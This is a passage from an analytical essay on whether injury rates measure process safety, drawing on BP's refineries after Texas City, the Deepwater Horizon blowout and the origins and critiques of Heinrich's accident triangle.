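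Managers had a much more favourable view of process safety than operators did. At Toledo, 54 per cent of operators disagreed that managers' actions put a high priority on process safety, compared with 12 per cent of operations managers. At Texas City the figures were 29 and 6 per cent. An executive who asked refinery managers about process safety would therefore have heard a more favourable account than operators would have given. Even at Cherry Point, which had the best results overall, 41 per cent of maintenance workers said that process safety came second to production.

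BP acquired Cherry Point and Carson from another oil company, ARCO, in 2000, and the panel thought their healthier cultures largely predated BP. Cherry Point also had only two plant managers between 1997 and late 2006, while Toledo and Whiting each had five. The differences between the refineries complicate the case against injury rates. All five had much the same executives and incentives but very different cultures, so judging refineries by injuries did not by itself ruin process safety. But it left executives poorly placed to distinguish a refinery with a healthier culture, such as Cherry Point, from one with a weaker culture, such as Toledo.

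That assumes the injury rates did not reveal the difference, and the panel reported that they were "not predictive of process safety performance" at the five refineries. This is a good reason not to have relied on them there, but it is weak evidence about the relationship in general. With only five sites, only a near-perfect match would stand out from chance. Two unrelated rankings of five refineries will be identical, or differ only by a swap of two neighbours, about one time in 24. A moderate link between injury rates and process safety could easily go undetected.

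Under-reporting, which already casts doubt on Texas City's figures, could also have distorted comparisons between refineries. BP's other American refineries also tied bonuses to injury rates, and the panel found that many hourly workers at Toledo, as at Texas City, feared blame for what they reported. If injuries went unreported most often at the refineries with the least trust, the sites that most needed executives' attention would have looked safer than they were. This is only a possibility, because the panel's evidence that workers kept quiet mostly concerns process incidents and near misses.

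### Inspections, leaks and near misses

BP had other figures that might have shown differences between the refineries, and it gave the panel those below. A high-potential incident is one whose most serious probable outcome is a major incident. Major incidents include deaths, large financial losses and some environmental releases, so not all high-potential incidents concern process safety.

| Refinery | Relief valves overdue for testing, 2002 | Relief valves overdue for testing, 2005 | Near misses reported per year | High-potential incidents, 2000–2005 | Major incidents, 2000–2005 |
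|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carson | 1,039 | 36 | 36 | 11 | 6 |
| Cherry Point | 0 | 5 | 295 | 5 | 1 |
| Texas City | 1,191 | 75 | 1,263 | 5 | 14 |
| Toledo | – | 0 | 48 | 29 | 6 |
| Whiting | 109 | 55 | 507 | 9 | 18 |

The refineries rank differently on these figures than in the survey. Carson's workforce was fairly positive in 2006, but the refinery had more than a thousand overdue relief valves in 2002. Whiting had the most major incidents but middling survey results. Losses of containment match the survey better. Toledo, the smallest of the five by capacity, had 99 in 2005, while Carson had 17 and Cherry Point and Whiting had fewer.

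Some of the numbers were also unreliable. BP reported no overdue inspections at Cherry Point for 2002, but its own audit that year had found 89 relief valves, 37 tanks and 81 pressure vessels overdue. The panel doubted the data because its consultants found overdue inspections there again in 2006, though the refinery might have caught up by the end of 2002. The refineries also counted differently. Toledo counted each overdue measurement of pipe wall thickness, while Carson counted whole piping systems, each with many measurement points. BP had told its board committee in 2003 that it would monitor overdue inspections, but three years later it still had no consistent way to total them.

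Near misses are harder to interpret because, as with leaks, better reporting raises the count. Cherry Point reported eight times as many as Carson, but this probably does not mean it was more dangerous. The panel suspected that Carson and Toledo were missing many near misses. It overstated the gap, though, when it doubted that Cherry Point could have had "more than 35 times the near misses" of either. By the panel's own counts, Cherry Point reported six to eight times as many. The larger figure comes from comparing ratios of near misses to major incidents, and Cherry Point had only one major incident in six years, too few for a meaningful ratio.

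The comparison between high-potential and major incidents is more convincing. One would expect more near misses than major incidents, but Texas City recorded 5 high-potential incidents and 14 major ones, and Whiting recorded 9 and 18. This may be partly because the high-potential category was new, since every refinery except Toledo recorded none before 2003. Even so, Whiting recorded ten major incidents from 2000 to 2002 and no high-potential ones.

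### Complacency

A long period without a process accident is weak evidence of safety, and the panel warned that it may itself increase the danger. "People can forget to be afraid," the panel wrote. As time passes, they lose sight of what a safeguard was for and let it deteriorate. When no accident follows, the lower standard becomes normal.

At the Whiting refinery, some relief valves had a rupture disk beneath them, a thin plate that bursts when the pressure below it gets too high. A disk responds to the difference in pressure between its two sides, so if pressure builds up above it, it will burst too late. In March 2006 the panel's consultants found pressure above several disks on a distillation tower, which could have made the relief system ineffective. Operators had recorded the abnormal readings for seven of the eight disks every quarter for two years.

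BP corrected the fault quickly. Its investigators found that the problem had gone on for seven years and that people had put off modifying the system because it seemed safe enough. They noted that the relief valves had "always operated properly when required". This is the reasoning the panel had in mind, because a relief system can go years without facing the emergency it exists for. BP's investigators blamed a failure to recognise the hazard but, in the panel's view, did not examine why trained people had failed to recognise it.

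Small accidents can also become too familiar to worry about. Someone wrote in an email that a minor fire at Toledo was a "non-event type of fire" of a kind seen many times over the years, and was not sure whether anyone had entered it in the reporting system. BP's investigators at Texas City likewise found that employees regarded small fires as a fact of life. Yet consultants had found an intense fear of catastrophe among the same workforce shortly before the explosion. Perhaps people can fear disaster in general and still not worry about a particular leak.

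### One company, after a disaster

The panel found weaknesses at all five refineries, including overdue inspections, tolerance of serious departures from safe practice and apparent complacency about major hazards. Together with the contracts and board reports, this is strong evidence that the problems extended beyond Texas City.

The panel's review is not evidence that BP was worse than its competitors. The panel talked to several other companies but had detailed data only for BP, and it said it could not judge whether BP's process safety was better or worse than other companies'. It was also looking for shortcomings, and it judged BP against a standard of excellence rather than the law. Specialists who spent two weeks at any large refinery would probably find some late inspections. The panel believed that BP's weaknesses, and its undue reliance on injury rates, were not unique to the company,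 and if that is right, some other companies presumably made the same mistake without having an explosion.

Another problem is that nobody had run the survey before, so it cannot show whether people would have given the same answers in 2004. They answered 14 months after the explosion, by which time many of them had heard a great deal about process safety for the first time.

### BP's response and the panel's recommendations

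In August 2005, on the day of the CSB's recommendation, BP promised to act promptly on whatever the panel advised, and it started making changes before the report came out in January 2007. In an interview with the panel in September 2006, Browne acknowledged that BP had not been clear enough about process safety. The next month he told employees that neither he nor the company had been passionate enough about the safety of its plants. The panel noticed a marked change from his earlier interview. It also said that BP's refineries would probably have been safer if he had led on process safety as he had on climate change.

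BP set up a central safety and operations group with its own auditors, and planned to recruit about half of them from outside the company. Before then, process safety audits had usually lasted a week, and nearly all the auditors had been BP employees. BP also said that the new managers of the Texas City and Toledo refineries would stay for at least five years. In 2006 the board committee began monitoring six process safety measures, including overdue inspections and uncontrolled releases.

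By 2006 all five refineries paid bonuses partly for "Great Days", which most of them defined as days without a safety, environmental or community incident. The panel did not consider this an effective measure of process safety, because a safety incident meant a recordable injury. It preferred another item in the 2006 bonus plans, the completion of repairs and changes identified in process safety audits.

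The panel made ten recommendations. Several concerned leadership, training and accountability, and one called for an independent monitor to report to BP's board every year for at least five years. The panel hoped other companies would also apply its advice. In April 2007 the US Department of Energy (2007) circulated the findings to its own facilities, which it said also depended on a sound safety culture and process safety management.

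The panel's recommendation most relevant to injury rates was that BP develop a set of leading and lagging process safety indicators and report them to everyone from refinery managers to the board. The industry had no common set, so the panel also asked BP to work with the CSB, unions and other companies to develop one. It said BP should not wait for the common set, because the company had enough expertise to design its own.

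## Deepwater Horizon: injury records and well safety on the rig

After Texas City, BP promised to change how it managed safety across the company, including in drilling. It was still making those changes in April 2010, when workers on the Deepwater Horizon lost control of BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico.

The third volume of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) is the main source on how the companies involved measured safety. The investigators interviewed managers and crew members and used internal documents disclosed in lawsuits over the spill. As at Texas City, they were looking for the causes of a disaster that had already happened, and they had the earlier one in mind. In the board's *At the Time of 2010 Gulf Blowout, Transocean, BP, Industry Associations* (2012), one investigator described an "eerie resemblance" between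 the two. The companies measured safety in similar ways to the refinery, but there is less evidence that the injury record affected decisions on the rig.

### How the crew lost control of the well

By 20 April the crew had finished drilling and were preparing to seal the well and leave. During drilling, heavy mud fills the well, and its weight holds back the oil and gas in the rock. Before leaving, the crew had to replace much of the mud with seawater, which is lighter. Cement at the bottom of the well would then have to hold back the oil and gas.

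The crew and BP's supervisors checked the cement with a negative pressure test, lowering the pressure inside the well and watching for anything flowing in. Pressure built up in the drill pipe, a sign that the well was not sealed, but a second pipe, the kill line, showed none. They accepted the kill line reading as evidence that the well was sealed. According to the CSB, fluid from an earlier step had probably plugged the kill line. The crew and supervisors had no written procedure for the test or standard for passing it.

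The crew kept replacing mud with seawater, and oil and gas entered the well, an inflow drillers call a kick. A crew that notices a kick early can control it by closing the well, but this crew missed or misread the signs until it was too late. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed meant to shut the well in an emergency, did not seal it. Gas reached the rig and ignited. Besides the 11 people killed, 17 were injured. According to Human Factors 101's *Macondo (Deepwater Horizon)*, the rig sank on 22 April and oil flowed into the Gulf for 87 days.

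### The rig's record and the companies' records

BP was in charge of the well and decided how to seal it. Transocean owned the rig and employed the drillers who watched for kicks. The companies had agreed that Transocean's safety system would govern drilling work on the rig, with some additions from BP, so both companies' injury figures are relevant.

Deepwater Horizon had gone seven years without a lost-time injury, according to Future Media Training's *Process Safety v Personal Safety*. A rough calculation suggests that this was more than luck. Transocean's company-wide rate for injuries that kept someone from working the next shift was 0.39 in 2009. If that rate is per 200,000 hours, and the rig kept 100 people at work for 12 hours a day, it would have had about six such injuries in seven years at the company's average rate. The chance of having none would be about 1 in 400. Either the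 rig was unusually good at preventing everyday injuries or some went unrecorded.

BP's company-wide figures were also improving. In July 2010 its chief executive, Tony Hayward, told employees that recordable injuries, days-away-from-work cases and deaths had all been on a downward trend, and called the blowout "a terrible exception to that trend". In 2009, BP's contractors in the Gulf of Mexico had a recordable injury rate of 0.54, and its own employees there had a rate of 0.9.

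Transocean as a whole was doing less well. The table shows its 2009 targets and its results up to October, as the CSB reported them.

| Measure | Target for 2009 | Result to October 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 0 | 4 |
| Recordable injury rate | below 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Rate of injuries preventing work on the next shift | below 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Potential severity rate (how bad incidents could have been) | below 30 | 45.31 |
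| Dropped objects that could have killed or seriously injured someone | below 129 | 137 |
| Major losses of containment | below 25 | 18 |

Transocean was missing all its safety targets. The only target it was meeting was for losses of containment, which it classed as environmental. Managers at its head office had enough bad news about personal safety to commission an outside review, so the simple account that good injury figures reassured everybody does not fit them.

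### The executives' visit

About seven hours before the blowout, four executives, two from each company, arrived on the rig by helicopter. Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial disasters, examined their visit in *Management walk-arounds* (2011), using testimony to a joint inquiry by the US Coast Guard and the Department of the Interior.

The executives had come partly to emphasise safety and to congratulate the crew on their injury record. Both companies were campaigning against hand injuries, so the visitors asked about these and how workers protected their hands. One of them knew of a trip hazard on another rig and wanted to know whether the Deepwater Horizon had it too. Meanwhile, the crew were having difficulty with the pressure test. According to Quality Digest, someone told the visitors about it but said it "was no big deal", and they did not ask how the crew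 were resolving it.

All four had worked as drilling engineers or rig managers. Hopkins argues that if they had paid attention to the well, they would "almost certainly" have recognised the warning signs and stopped the work. In an extract in The Australian Pipeliner's *Keynote speech to put safety on the agenda*, he says they did look at details, but at "a biased sample". They concentrated on everyday hazards, and on physical conditions more than on what people were doing.

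The evidence on what the executives asked about is good, since much of it comes from their own testimony. It is less certain that different questions would have prevented the blowout. Experienced people on the rig, whose job was to judge the test, had seen the readings and convinced themselves of a mistaken explanation. The executives had just arrived and might well have accepted it too. But they were senior enough to stop the work, and having to explain the readings to an outsider might have exposed the mistake.

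The executives' questions also matched what their companies measured. Both companies tracked injury rates and set targets for them, but neither had a target for how quickly a crew noticed a kick.

### What BP measured in the Gulf

BP's way of measuring safety had improved somewhat since Texas City. In 2004 the safety measures in the refinery managers' contracts covered only deaths, injuries and vehicle accidents. By 2009 the leaders of BP's Gulf business received a report, known as the Maroon Book, that also covered releases and spills.

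| Measure in BP's Gulf of Mexico report, 2009 | BP | Contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Recordable injury rate | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| Days-away-from-work case rate | 0 | 0.1 |
| Losses of containment | 26 | 2 |
| Flammable gas releases | 11 | 0 |
| Oil spills | 8 | 1 |
| Overdue inspections and tests | no figures | no figures |
| Major accident risk assessments completed | no figures | no figures |

The two measures for which BP gave no figures were leading indicators, and nearly all the rest were lagging indicators. BP also sent its senior executives and board a quarterly report on exploration and production worldwide, but the report included no targets for comparison.

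The Gulf report did not include kicks, although several Transocean rigs working for BP had experienced them. A count of losses of containment misses a kick if the crew close the well in time, because nothing escapes. The contractors looked safer than BP on every measure of releases in the table, probably because BP operated production platforms full of pipework carrying oil and gas. The measures suited a platform reasonably well, but they gave little information about whether a drilling crew could control a well.

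The CSB examined individual performance plans for BP employees connected with Macondo. The plans included injury rates, along with items such as completing training and following BP's policies, but lacked several of the measures in the Gulf report. In interviews, BP's drilling managers and engineers said that safety audits, reviews and scorecards mainly addressed personal safety.

The plans also set cost goals. A former vice-president for drilling testified to "incredible pressure" to reduce costs in 2008 and 2009. He had cut costs by hundreds of millions of dollars while raising production. He said that he had tried to keep leaders from putting pressure on the supervisors at the wells. The vice-president at the time of the blowout told the CSB that his plan contained several cost goals and none for process safety. BP did not give the investigators the plan, so this relies on his account.

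### Transocean's safety cards and bonuses

Transocean managed safety mainly by having crews discuss hazards before each task and having everyone on a rig fill in a card each day describing safe or unsafe behaviour by colleagues. Like the observation programme at Texas City, the cards tended to record everyday hazards that were easy to see. One crew member told the CSB that he had received a card for not wearing safety glasses.

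The daily quota also led people to write cards for the sake of it. Crew members said safety meetings dealt mostly with how many cards people had written and little with what was in them. Some hesitated to write anything negative because they believed a card could get a colleague fired. This is some reason to suspect that the rig's record undercounted injuries, though it is not evidence that anyone hid one.

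Steven Newman, Transocean's president, doubted the figures months before the blowout. In September 2009 he wrote to senior managers, "I am not convinced at all that we have the right leading indicators." He said the indicators the company reported were "all just different incident metrics" and did nothing to prevent accidents. He suggested asking rig managers how many tasks had gone ahead without a discussion of the hazards. He expected them all to answer zero, and he could then ask how they knew.

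Newman was right that the existing measures were weak. His alternative would at least have sent managers out to watch the work, but a crew can hold a discussion before every task without mentioning the most important hazard. A 2009 internal audit of the Deepwater Horizon barely examined the quality of these discussions. The auditors noted two safety indicators, both injury rates.

The executives' bonus scheme for 2009 weighted financial results at 70 per cent, the building of new rigs at 10 per cent and safety at 20 per cent. Safety was measured by the recordable injury rate, the potential severity rate and the number of dangerous dropped objects. Texas City's bonus plan had given safety 10 per cent and measured it by the recordable injury rate alone.

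Transocean's scheme did more than count injuries, as two of its measures tried to account for how serious an incident could have been. Under the formula, executives had still earned 115 per cent of the target payment for safety in 2010, which Transocean called its "best year in safety". The recordable rate was 0.74 and the potential severity rate was 35.4, both better than in the first ten months of 2009.

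Even if the recordable rate included the 11 deaths, they would have raised it by only about 0.06 at a company whose workers put in, for example, 40 million hours a year. The potential severity rate should have reflected the disaster better, since few incidents could be worse than a blowout. But it combined scores from incidents across the company, and improvement elsewhere apparently outweighed the blowout.

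Because of the deaths, the board's pay committee overrode the formula and cut to zero the part of the safety payment based on the recordable rate, which reduced it from 115 to 67.4 per cent overall. The remaining bonuses caused an outcry when they became public. Transocean's chief executive apologised, and the executives donated their safety bonuses to the families of the dead.

### Two earlier kicks

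Four months before the blowout, another Transocean crew came close to a similar disaster. In December 2009 the Sedco 711, a rig drilling for Shell in the North Sea, had a kick, an unplanned flow of fluid into the well, after the crew had tested a barrier in the well and relied on it. They were slow to notice the flow, and mud and gas came up onto the rig. Nothing ignited, and the blowout preventer sealed the well. Transocean lost 11 days of work and about €5.2 million.

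The incident would have had almost no effect on an injury rate. Transocean still investigated it, and its North Sea office prepared an advisory about placing too much trust in a tested barrier, explaining away data, and doing other tasks that made the well hard to monitor. A shorter version for the Gulf mainly described changes to a manual, but it included the most important warning: "Do not be complacent because the reservoir has been isolated and inflow tested."

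The Gulf advisory was dated 5 April 2010, 15 days before the Macondo blowout, but the Deepwater Horizon's crew never received it. The manager who should have forwarded it was on holiday and later testified that he never saw the email. The person covering for him did not forward it either. Transocean also posted the advisory on an internal system, which notified only employees who had subscribed to updates.

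The second warning came at Macondo itself on 8 March 2010, when the Deepwater Horizon's crew took about 30 minutes to notice a kick. By then, 35 barrels had flowed into the well. According to Transocean's figures, its crews detected 84 per cent of kicks in 2009 before they reached 20 barrels. A slow response is worrying because a kick becomes more dangerous as it grows.

BP's rules required a report of the 8 March kick in its incident system, but nobody filed one. The BP manager responsible for the rig later said he did not know about the rule. BP's specialists studied the geology and recommended better communication, but did not examine why the crew reacted slowly. Transocean's report attributed the kick to unexpected pressure and listed no corrective action. After the blowout, the same BP manager described the response to the kick as "very poor".

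The CSB considers both kicks missed opportunities. That judgment is fair, though made in hindsight. The Sedco 711 incident was so similar to what happened at Macondo that a crew who had read about it might have taken the pressure readings more seriously. But they might not have, since people often read about someone else's accident and conclude that they would not have made the same mistake.

### What the crew thought of safety on the rig

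Lloyd's Register, a British firm that inspects ships and advises on safety, carried out the outside review that Transocean commissioned in 2009. Its consultants presented their findings on the Deepwater Horizon in March 2010, a month before the blowout. They judged the rig "relatively strong in many of the core aspects of safety management". Almost everyone who took part felt able to raise safety concerns and expected managers on the rig to act on them. But they felt they had little influence over decisions made higher up in the company.

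Two months before the Texas City explosion, the Telos consultants had reported an exceptional fear of catastrophe among workers there. Lloyd's Register found mostly confidence among workers on the Deepwater Horizon. The two surveys asked different questions, so their results aren't closely comparable, but it seems that workers don't always sense a disaster coming.

The crew were confident partly because of the injury record. They judged the rig's safety by its lost-time injuries and described the lost-time rate as a "key driver" of safe behaviour. This is the most direct evidence that the record influenced how people on the rig thought about safety, but it does not show that they used the record to assess the well. They also had other reasons for confidence, such as the trust between crews.

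Some of the findings are hard to reconcile with the stories of people losing their jobs over safety cards. A worker might trust his supervisor on the rig but still fear what would happen if a card reached the office onshore. People may also speak more freely to accident investigators than to consultants their employer hired.

### Why the reforms after Texas City did not reach the rig

BP's main response to Texas City was the Operating Management System, a new system of rules for managing safety. It covered process safety in far more detail than the old system and applied to drilling as well as refining. BP announced it in 2006, tried it out in 2007 and began introducing it widely in 2008. BP reported that its Gulf business had adopted the system by the end of 2009. But an employee in the drilling department told the CSB that the department had only started to do so in 2010.

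The people planning the Macondo well therefore used an older method of assessing risk, which BP had designed to make drilling more efficient. It defined risks as events that might affect the "delivery of well objectives". The planners rated the cost of a well control problem as medium, between $1 million and $3 million, and proposed no further precautions. The CSB thinks they were considering the loss of part of the well, such as a stuck pipe, and not a blowout. The disaster eventually cost more than $42 billion, according to Human Factors 101.

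In January 2010, BP's Gulf business identified loss of well control, which can lead to a blowout, as one of its two greatest accident risks in drilling, and put the Deepwater Horizon in the high-risk category. But it planned detailed studies and new safeguards only for rigs it owned, and it owned just one drilling rig in the Gulf. Contractors ran the others. Under BP's rules, it should have tried to carry out the same studies with its contractors, but it had not done so with Transocean.

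The contract's safety terms were also out of date. When BP and Transocean revised them in September 2009, they referred to the system that BP had already replaced. Stricter requirements on major hazards were due to apply from September 2010. The five-page document meant to reconcile the two companies' safety systems covered six subjects. Five concerned personal safety, such as protection from falls, and the sixth was incident reporting. The document did not mention loss of well control.

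Transocean's safety manager for North America testified that a vessel cannot run two safety systems at once, so one has to take priority, and that the companies can use such a document to specify exceptions. This is a good argument for using Transocean's system on Transocean's rig, though it doesn't explain why the exceptions covered falls and protective clothing but not blowouts.

A stronger defence of BP came from Kathleen Sutcliffe, an expert on safety culture who assessed the company for the litigation. She concluded that BP had "succeeded in creating a well elaborated safety culture", citing its regular reviews of safety performance and its efforts to learn from incidents. The CSB acknowledged these strengths but objected that she had not assessed whether BP followed its own policies at Macondo. This is a good objection, because the trouble there was more a failure to apply rules than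 a lack of them. BP's own investigation of the blowout offers little help on the question because it did not analyse management and organisational causes.

BP's reforms were slow to reach offshore drilling, and slowest where a contractor owned the rig. This might have happened even if BP had never calculated an injury rate, but the rates may have made the delay harder to see. The Gulf report had a line for completed risk assessments, which could have shown that none had been done for contractors' rigs, but BP left it blank.

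### The offshore regulator's safety awards

The Minerals Management Service, the federal agency that then regulated offshore drilling, also used measures of personal safety to choose candidates for its safety awards. According to the CSB, BP and Transocean had received 15 of these awards, and BP was a finalist for another at the time of the blowout. The agency published investigations of selected serious accidents but did not require companies to investigate their own.

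On 2 April 2010, in the same month as the Deepwater Horizon disaster, an explosion killed seven workers at the Tesoro refinery in Anacortes, Washington. A few weeks earlier, the refinery had won a national industry safety award based on injury records. Like Kletz's cases, this one shows that a disaster can follow a good injury record, but not how often this happens.

Awards for low injury numbers may do little harm if a regulator also inspects for major hazards. But they show what the agency chose to celebrate, and they gave executives another reason to think their offshore operations were safe.

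### Whether the injury record affected any decision

The evidence that improving injury rates contributed to the disaster is weaker for the Deepwater Horizon than for Texas City, where a BP vice-president said that executives had decided not to intervene because injury rates were improving. There is no comparable statement about the Deepwater Horizon. The people who accepted the pressure test were looking at pressure readings, and the evidence does not suggest that the rig's seven years without a lost-time injury influenced their decision. They could have made the same mistake just as easily on a rig with a poor injury record.

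The record's influence was more indirect. It was one reason for the executives' visit, and the companies' focus on injuries helped determine what the visitors asked about. The record also contributed to the crew's belief that they worked on a safe rig. Such a belief could make someone readier to accept a comforting explanation for a bad reading, but this is a guess that none of the evidence tests.

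Hayward's message to employees is a better indication of how BP's leaders thought. Three years after the Baker Panel explained why falling injury rates are a poor measure of process safety, he still cited them as proof that BP's safety record had been improving. He may only have been trying to reassure a shaken workforce, and he had told shareholders in 2008 that BP's "intense focus on process safety" continued. But if the measures he cited cannot show a growing risk of blowouts, they are no reason to call this one an exception.

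The CSB suggests tracking how quickly crews respond to kicks, a better measure that would have drawn attention to the slow response on 8 March. One rig has too few kicks for a reliable rate, but Transocean ran a large fleet and already collected the data. In its review of well control in 2009, the reviewers' biggest concern was "riser unloading", in which gas gets past the blowout preventer and drives mud up the pipe to the rig. They counted six cases in a year and recommended treating every sign of a kick as real and closing the well quickly. Transocean did not factor any of this into its executives' bonuses.

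## Why minor injuries were expected to predict disasters

When Hayward cited falling injuries as evidence that BP had been getting safer, he relied on a long-held assumption in industry that minor injuries, deaths and disasters rise and fall together. Its best-known form is the accident triangle, which began with Herbert William Heinrich, who worked for the Travelers Insurance Company in the United States. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Heinrich estimated that of every 330 accidents, 300 hurt nobody, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety trainers usually draw this as a triangle, with the major injury at the top and the 300 injury-free accidents at the bottom.

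In the late 1960s Frank Bird produced a new version from 1.7 million accident reports by almost 300 companies. For each serious injury he counted 10 minor injuries, 30 accidents that damaged property and 600 near misses. His numbers don't match the earlier ones, though he also used different categories.

### Where the ratio came from

Nobody can check Heinrich's figures, because his records have disappeared. In *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011), the American safety consultant Fred Manuele therefore compared the four editions of the book. Heinrich used 75,000 accident reports for a separate claim about what causes accidents, though popular accounts often cite them as the source of the ratio. In the first three editions, he describes the source of the ratio only as an "absorbing study". In the fourth, published in 1959, he adds that the study covered more than 5,000 cases.

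Manuele points out that, at Heinrich's ratio, more than 4,500 of those cases must have been accidents without injuries, which companies rarely kept files on. He doubts the data ever existed. That may be too harsh, since Heinrich called the ratio an estimate and could have got the number of no-injury accidents by asking people instead of reading files.

Heinrich also changed his description of the 330 accidents twice. In 1931 he wrote that they all had the same cause. In 1941 he dropped that claim and called them similar accidents "of the same kind", and in 1950 he added that they involved the same person. He did not explain either change, and the numbers stayed the same.

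Heinrich's definition of a major injury matters more for BP, because most recordable injuries would meet it. He counted any injury reported to an insurer or to the state compensation authorities as major, and a scratch or bruise that needed only first aid as minor. The recordable injury rate therefore measures the top of Heinrich's triangle, which has no separate layer for deaths or for explosions that kill 15 people. Manuele describes a safety director who thought his company had confirmed the ratio because it had one death and 30 injuries that kept people off work, but all 31 were major by Heinrich's definition.

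### How a ratio became advice

Even an accurate ratio would not be a reason to concentrate on small accidents, because reducing minor injuries will reduce major ones only if it removes a cause that they share. Suppose a workshop has 29 minor injuries a year, mostly cut hands, and one major injury. If the owner buys better gloves and the minor injuries fall to ten, the ratio changes from 29:1 to 10:1, but a worker is still as likely to crush an arm in a press. *Is the Principle of a Stable Heinrich Ratio a Myth?* also uses thought experiments to argue that a fixed ratio has "a dubious logical foundation".

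Heinrich believed that minor and major injuries share causes. He wrote that minor injuries hold "the most valuable clues to accident causes", and that accidents without injury mostly have the same causes as major injuries. He attributed 88 per cent of accidents to unsafe acts and 10 per cent to unsafe equipment or surroundings, and considered the other 2 per cent unpreventable. If he was right, better behaviour would reduce accidents at every level of the triangle. Texas City's managers made almost the same claim about their injuries in 2001.

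The 88 per cent figure depends on how Heinrich sorted his 75,000 reports. He assigned each accident a single cause, either a person or a physical hazard. Manuele contrasts this with a study of 91,773 injuries reported in Pennsylvania in 1953, which allowed an injury to have both causes. The study attributed 92 per cent of the nonfatal injuries to hazardous conditions and 93 per cent to unsafe acts. If nearly every accident involves both, a company can choose which to work on, and retraining a worker is usually easier than changing the equipment or the way managers organise the work. Manuele thinks the 88 per cent figure misdirected safety work more than any of Heinrich's other ideas.

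Critics disagree about how far Heinrich is to blame for the way people used his triangle. *Thinking about process safety indicators* (Hopkins, 2009) cites Andrew Hale, a safety researcher at Delft University of Technology, as saying that many commentators misread it to mean that minor accidents are precursors of major ones. But Heinrich's claim about common causes invited that reading. In his defence, from 1941 he limited the ratio to accidents of the same kind, which later users often forgot. For example, a graphic in the U.S. Air Force's *Too many incidents* omits this limit and presents the estimate as a forecast that for every 29 minor injuries, "there will be one serious injury".

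Lynn Dunlop's *Beyond the safety triangle* (2013) includes an apparent retraction by Heinrich, made 50 years after he devised the triangle, in which he accepts that severe and minor injuries have different causes. The words cannot be his, because he died in 1962.

### The case for shared causes

The idea behind the triangle is better than Heinrich's evidence for it. In Hale's example, as Dunlop describes it, an object falling from a crane may kill the person underneath, graze him or miss him, and which one happens is largely luck. A site that records the misses can find out before anybody dies that its crews secure loads badly.

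The argument also applies to accidents that look nothing alike. Suppose a refinery cuts its maintenance staff and its supervisors. Broken steps and corroded pipes go unrepaired, which makes both falls and fires more likely. With fewer supervisors, some workers stop wearing goggles or testing for gas before they open a pipe. The falls and the fire would both result from the cuts, but because falls are much more common, they will probably happen first.

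One of Manuele's own cases supports this argument, although he rejects the triangle. At a plant that produced a toxic gas, managers declined to replace a deteriorating alarm system and cut the maintenance staff by a third. Supervisors let people enter an enclosed area without testing the air, and eventually a worker went in and died. The same cuts and lax supervision could easily have caused everyday injuries as well. According to the CSB, the Telos consultants at Texas City concluded that managers who accepted serious hazards could encourage workers to tolerate risks in their own behaviour.

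There is also a practical argument for counting injuries. Hopkins accepts that a single site may go many years without a death, so its managers need to count something more frequent, such as injuries, to judge whether safety is improving. ISHN's *A new view of the great safety pyramid* reports a similar defence by the safety writer Rebbitt, who considers Heinrich's numbers questionable but thinks ratios can reveal trends and give early warning.

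### Why falls and explosions are different

Kletz came to distrust injury rates while working at ICI, a British chemical company. In *Lessons from Disaster*, Kletz (1993) recalls that the lost-time rate was the only measure of safety there in the 1950s. The production director berated managers whose rate was too high, so they worked hard to persuade injured men to stay at work.

After several fatal fires in the mid-1960s, ICI's petrochemicals division made Kletz its full-time technical safety adviser. He decided to concentrate on fires and explosions and to pay little attention to the lost-time rate. Mechanical accidents, such as falls, were the most common, but fires, explosions and other technical accidents caused half the deaths and the most serious injuries.

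An explosion at ICI shows how little an injury rate can reveal. A storage tank had a nitrogen supply to keep oxygen away from the flammable liquid inside. At some point somebody closed the valve between the supply and the tank, and nobody had looked at the valve for seven months when the tank exploded. Investigators then found that the gas in the nitrogen supply was 15 per cent oxygen. If the valve had been open, the explosion might have spread to the other tanks on the same supply. Faults like these hurt nobody until something ignites, and a campaign against cuts and falls would not have uncovered them.

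Hopkins notes that nobody in the airline industry would judge flight safety by how often staff get hurt. HPOG's *Occupational safety vs process safety* compares a plant to a ship. A campaign to keep the decks tidy might prevent nearly all injuries, and even some deaths, but it would not affect how the crew store explosive cargo or steer the ship.

This reply limits where the triangle applies but does not refute the crane example. Near misses with crane loads are still informative about deaths from crane loads, and small gas leaks about fires. Hale advises separating events that could have become disasters, such as a leak that disperses, from those that could not, such as a trip on the stairs.

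Safety specialists often use the amount of energy involved as a rough guide. Manuele accepts that frequent accidents may predict severe ones where there is a lot of energy, as with heavy vehicles or electricity. But Dunlop points out that this is less helpful at a site with many high-energy hazards, because it does not show which to tackle first.

The psychologist James Reason offers another distinction, between accidents that happen to individuals and accidents that happen to organisations, quoted in The Chemical Engineer's *Process vs Personal Safety*. The distinction is a little too simple, since the worker in Manuele's case died alone, but mainly because of decisions managers had made about alarms and staffing.

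By 2006 at least one senior BP executive agreed with the critics. According to ISHN's *Accidents just happen*, John Mogford, a senior vice-president for safety and operations, told a process safety conference, "Do not get seduced by personal accident measures".

An injury rate can miss a growing risk of explosion, as the critics say, but that doesn't show how often it will. Their examples mostly concern immediate causes, such as a closed valve, while the best argument for the triangle concerns underlying causes. Kletz himself partly blamed the tank explosion on poor training, because nobody had convinced the operators that they needed the nitrogen. Poor training can cause everyday injuries too, so the two kinds of accident share some causes. The dispute is over whether those shared causes account for enough of the change in an injury rate to make the rate a useful warning.

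### Two hazards in one number

Suppose a company has 100 injuries a year, 98 from everyday hazards and 2 from process hazards. It trains its workers to avoid falls and cuts, which halves the everyday risk, but neglects its pipes and valves, which doubles the process risk. It can then expect 49 everyday injuries and 4 process injuries, or 53 in all. Its injury rate falls by 47 per cent even though the process risk has doubled.

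The table compares this with two other possibilities. The numbers are invented, and the hours worked stay the same throughout.

| What happens | Everyday injuries | Process injuries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 98 | 2 | 100 |
| Everyday risk halves, process risk stays the same | 49 | 2 | 51 |
| Everyday risk halves, process risk doubles | 49 | 4 | 53 |
| Supervision deteriorates and both risks double | 196 | 4 | 200 |

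The neglected pipes and valves make the total 53 instead of 51. Nobody would notice the difference, because a yearly count that averages about 50 is often seven or more above or below that average by chance. Once everyday injuries have halved, process injuries would have to rise from 2 to more than 51 before the total exceeded its starting level.

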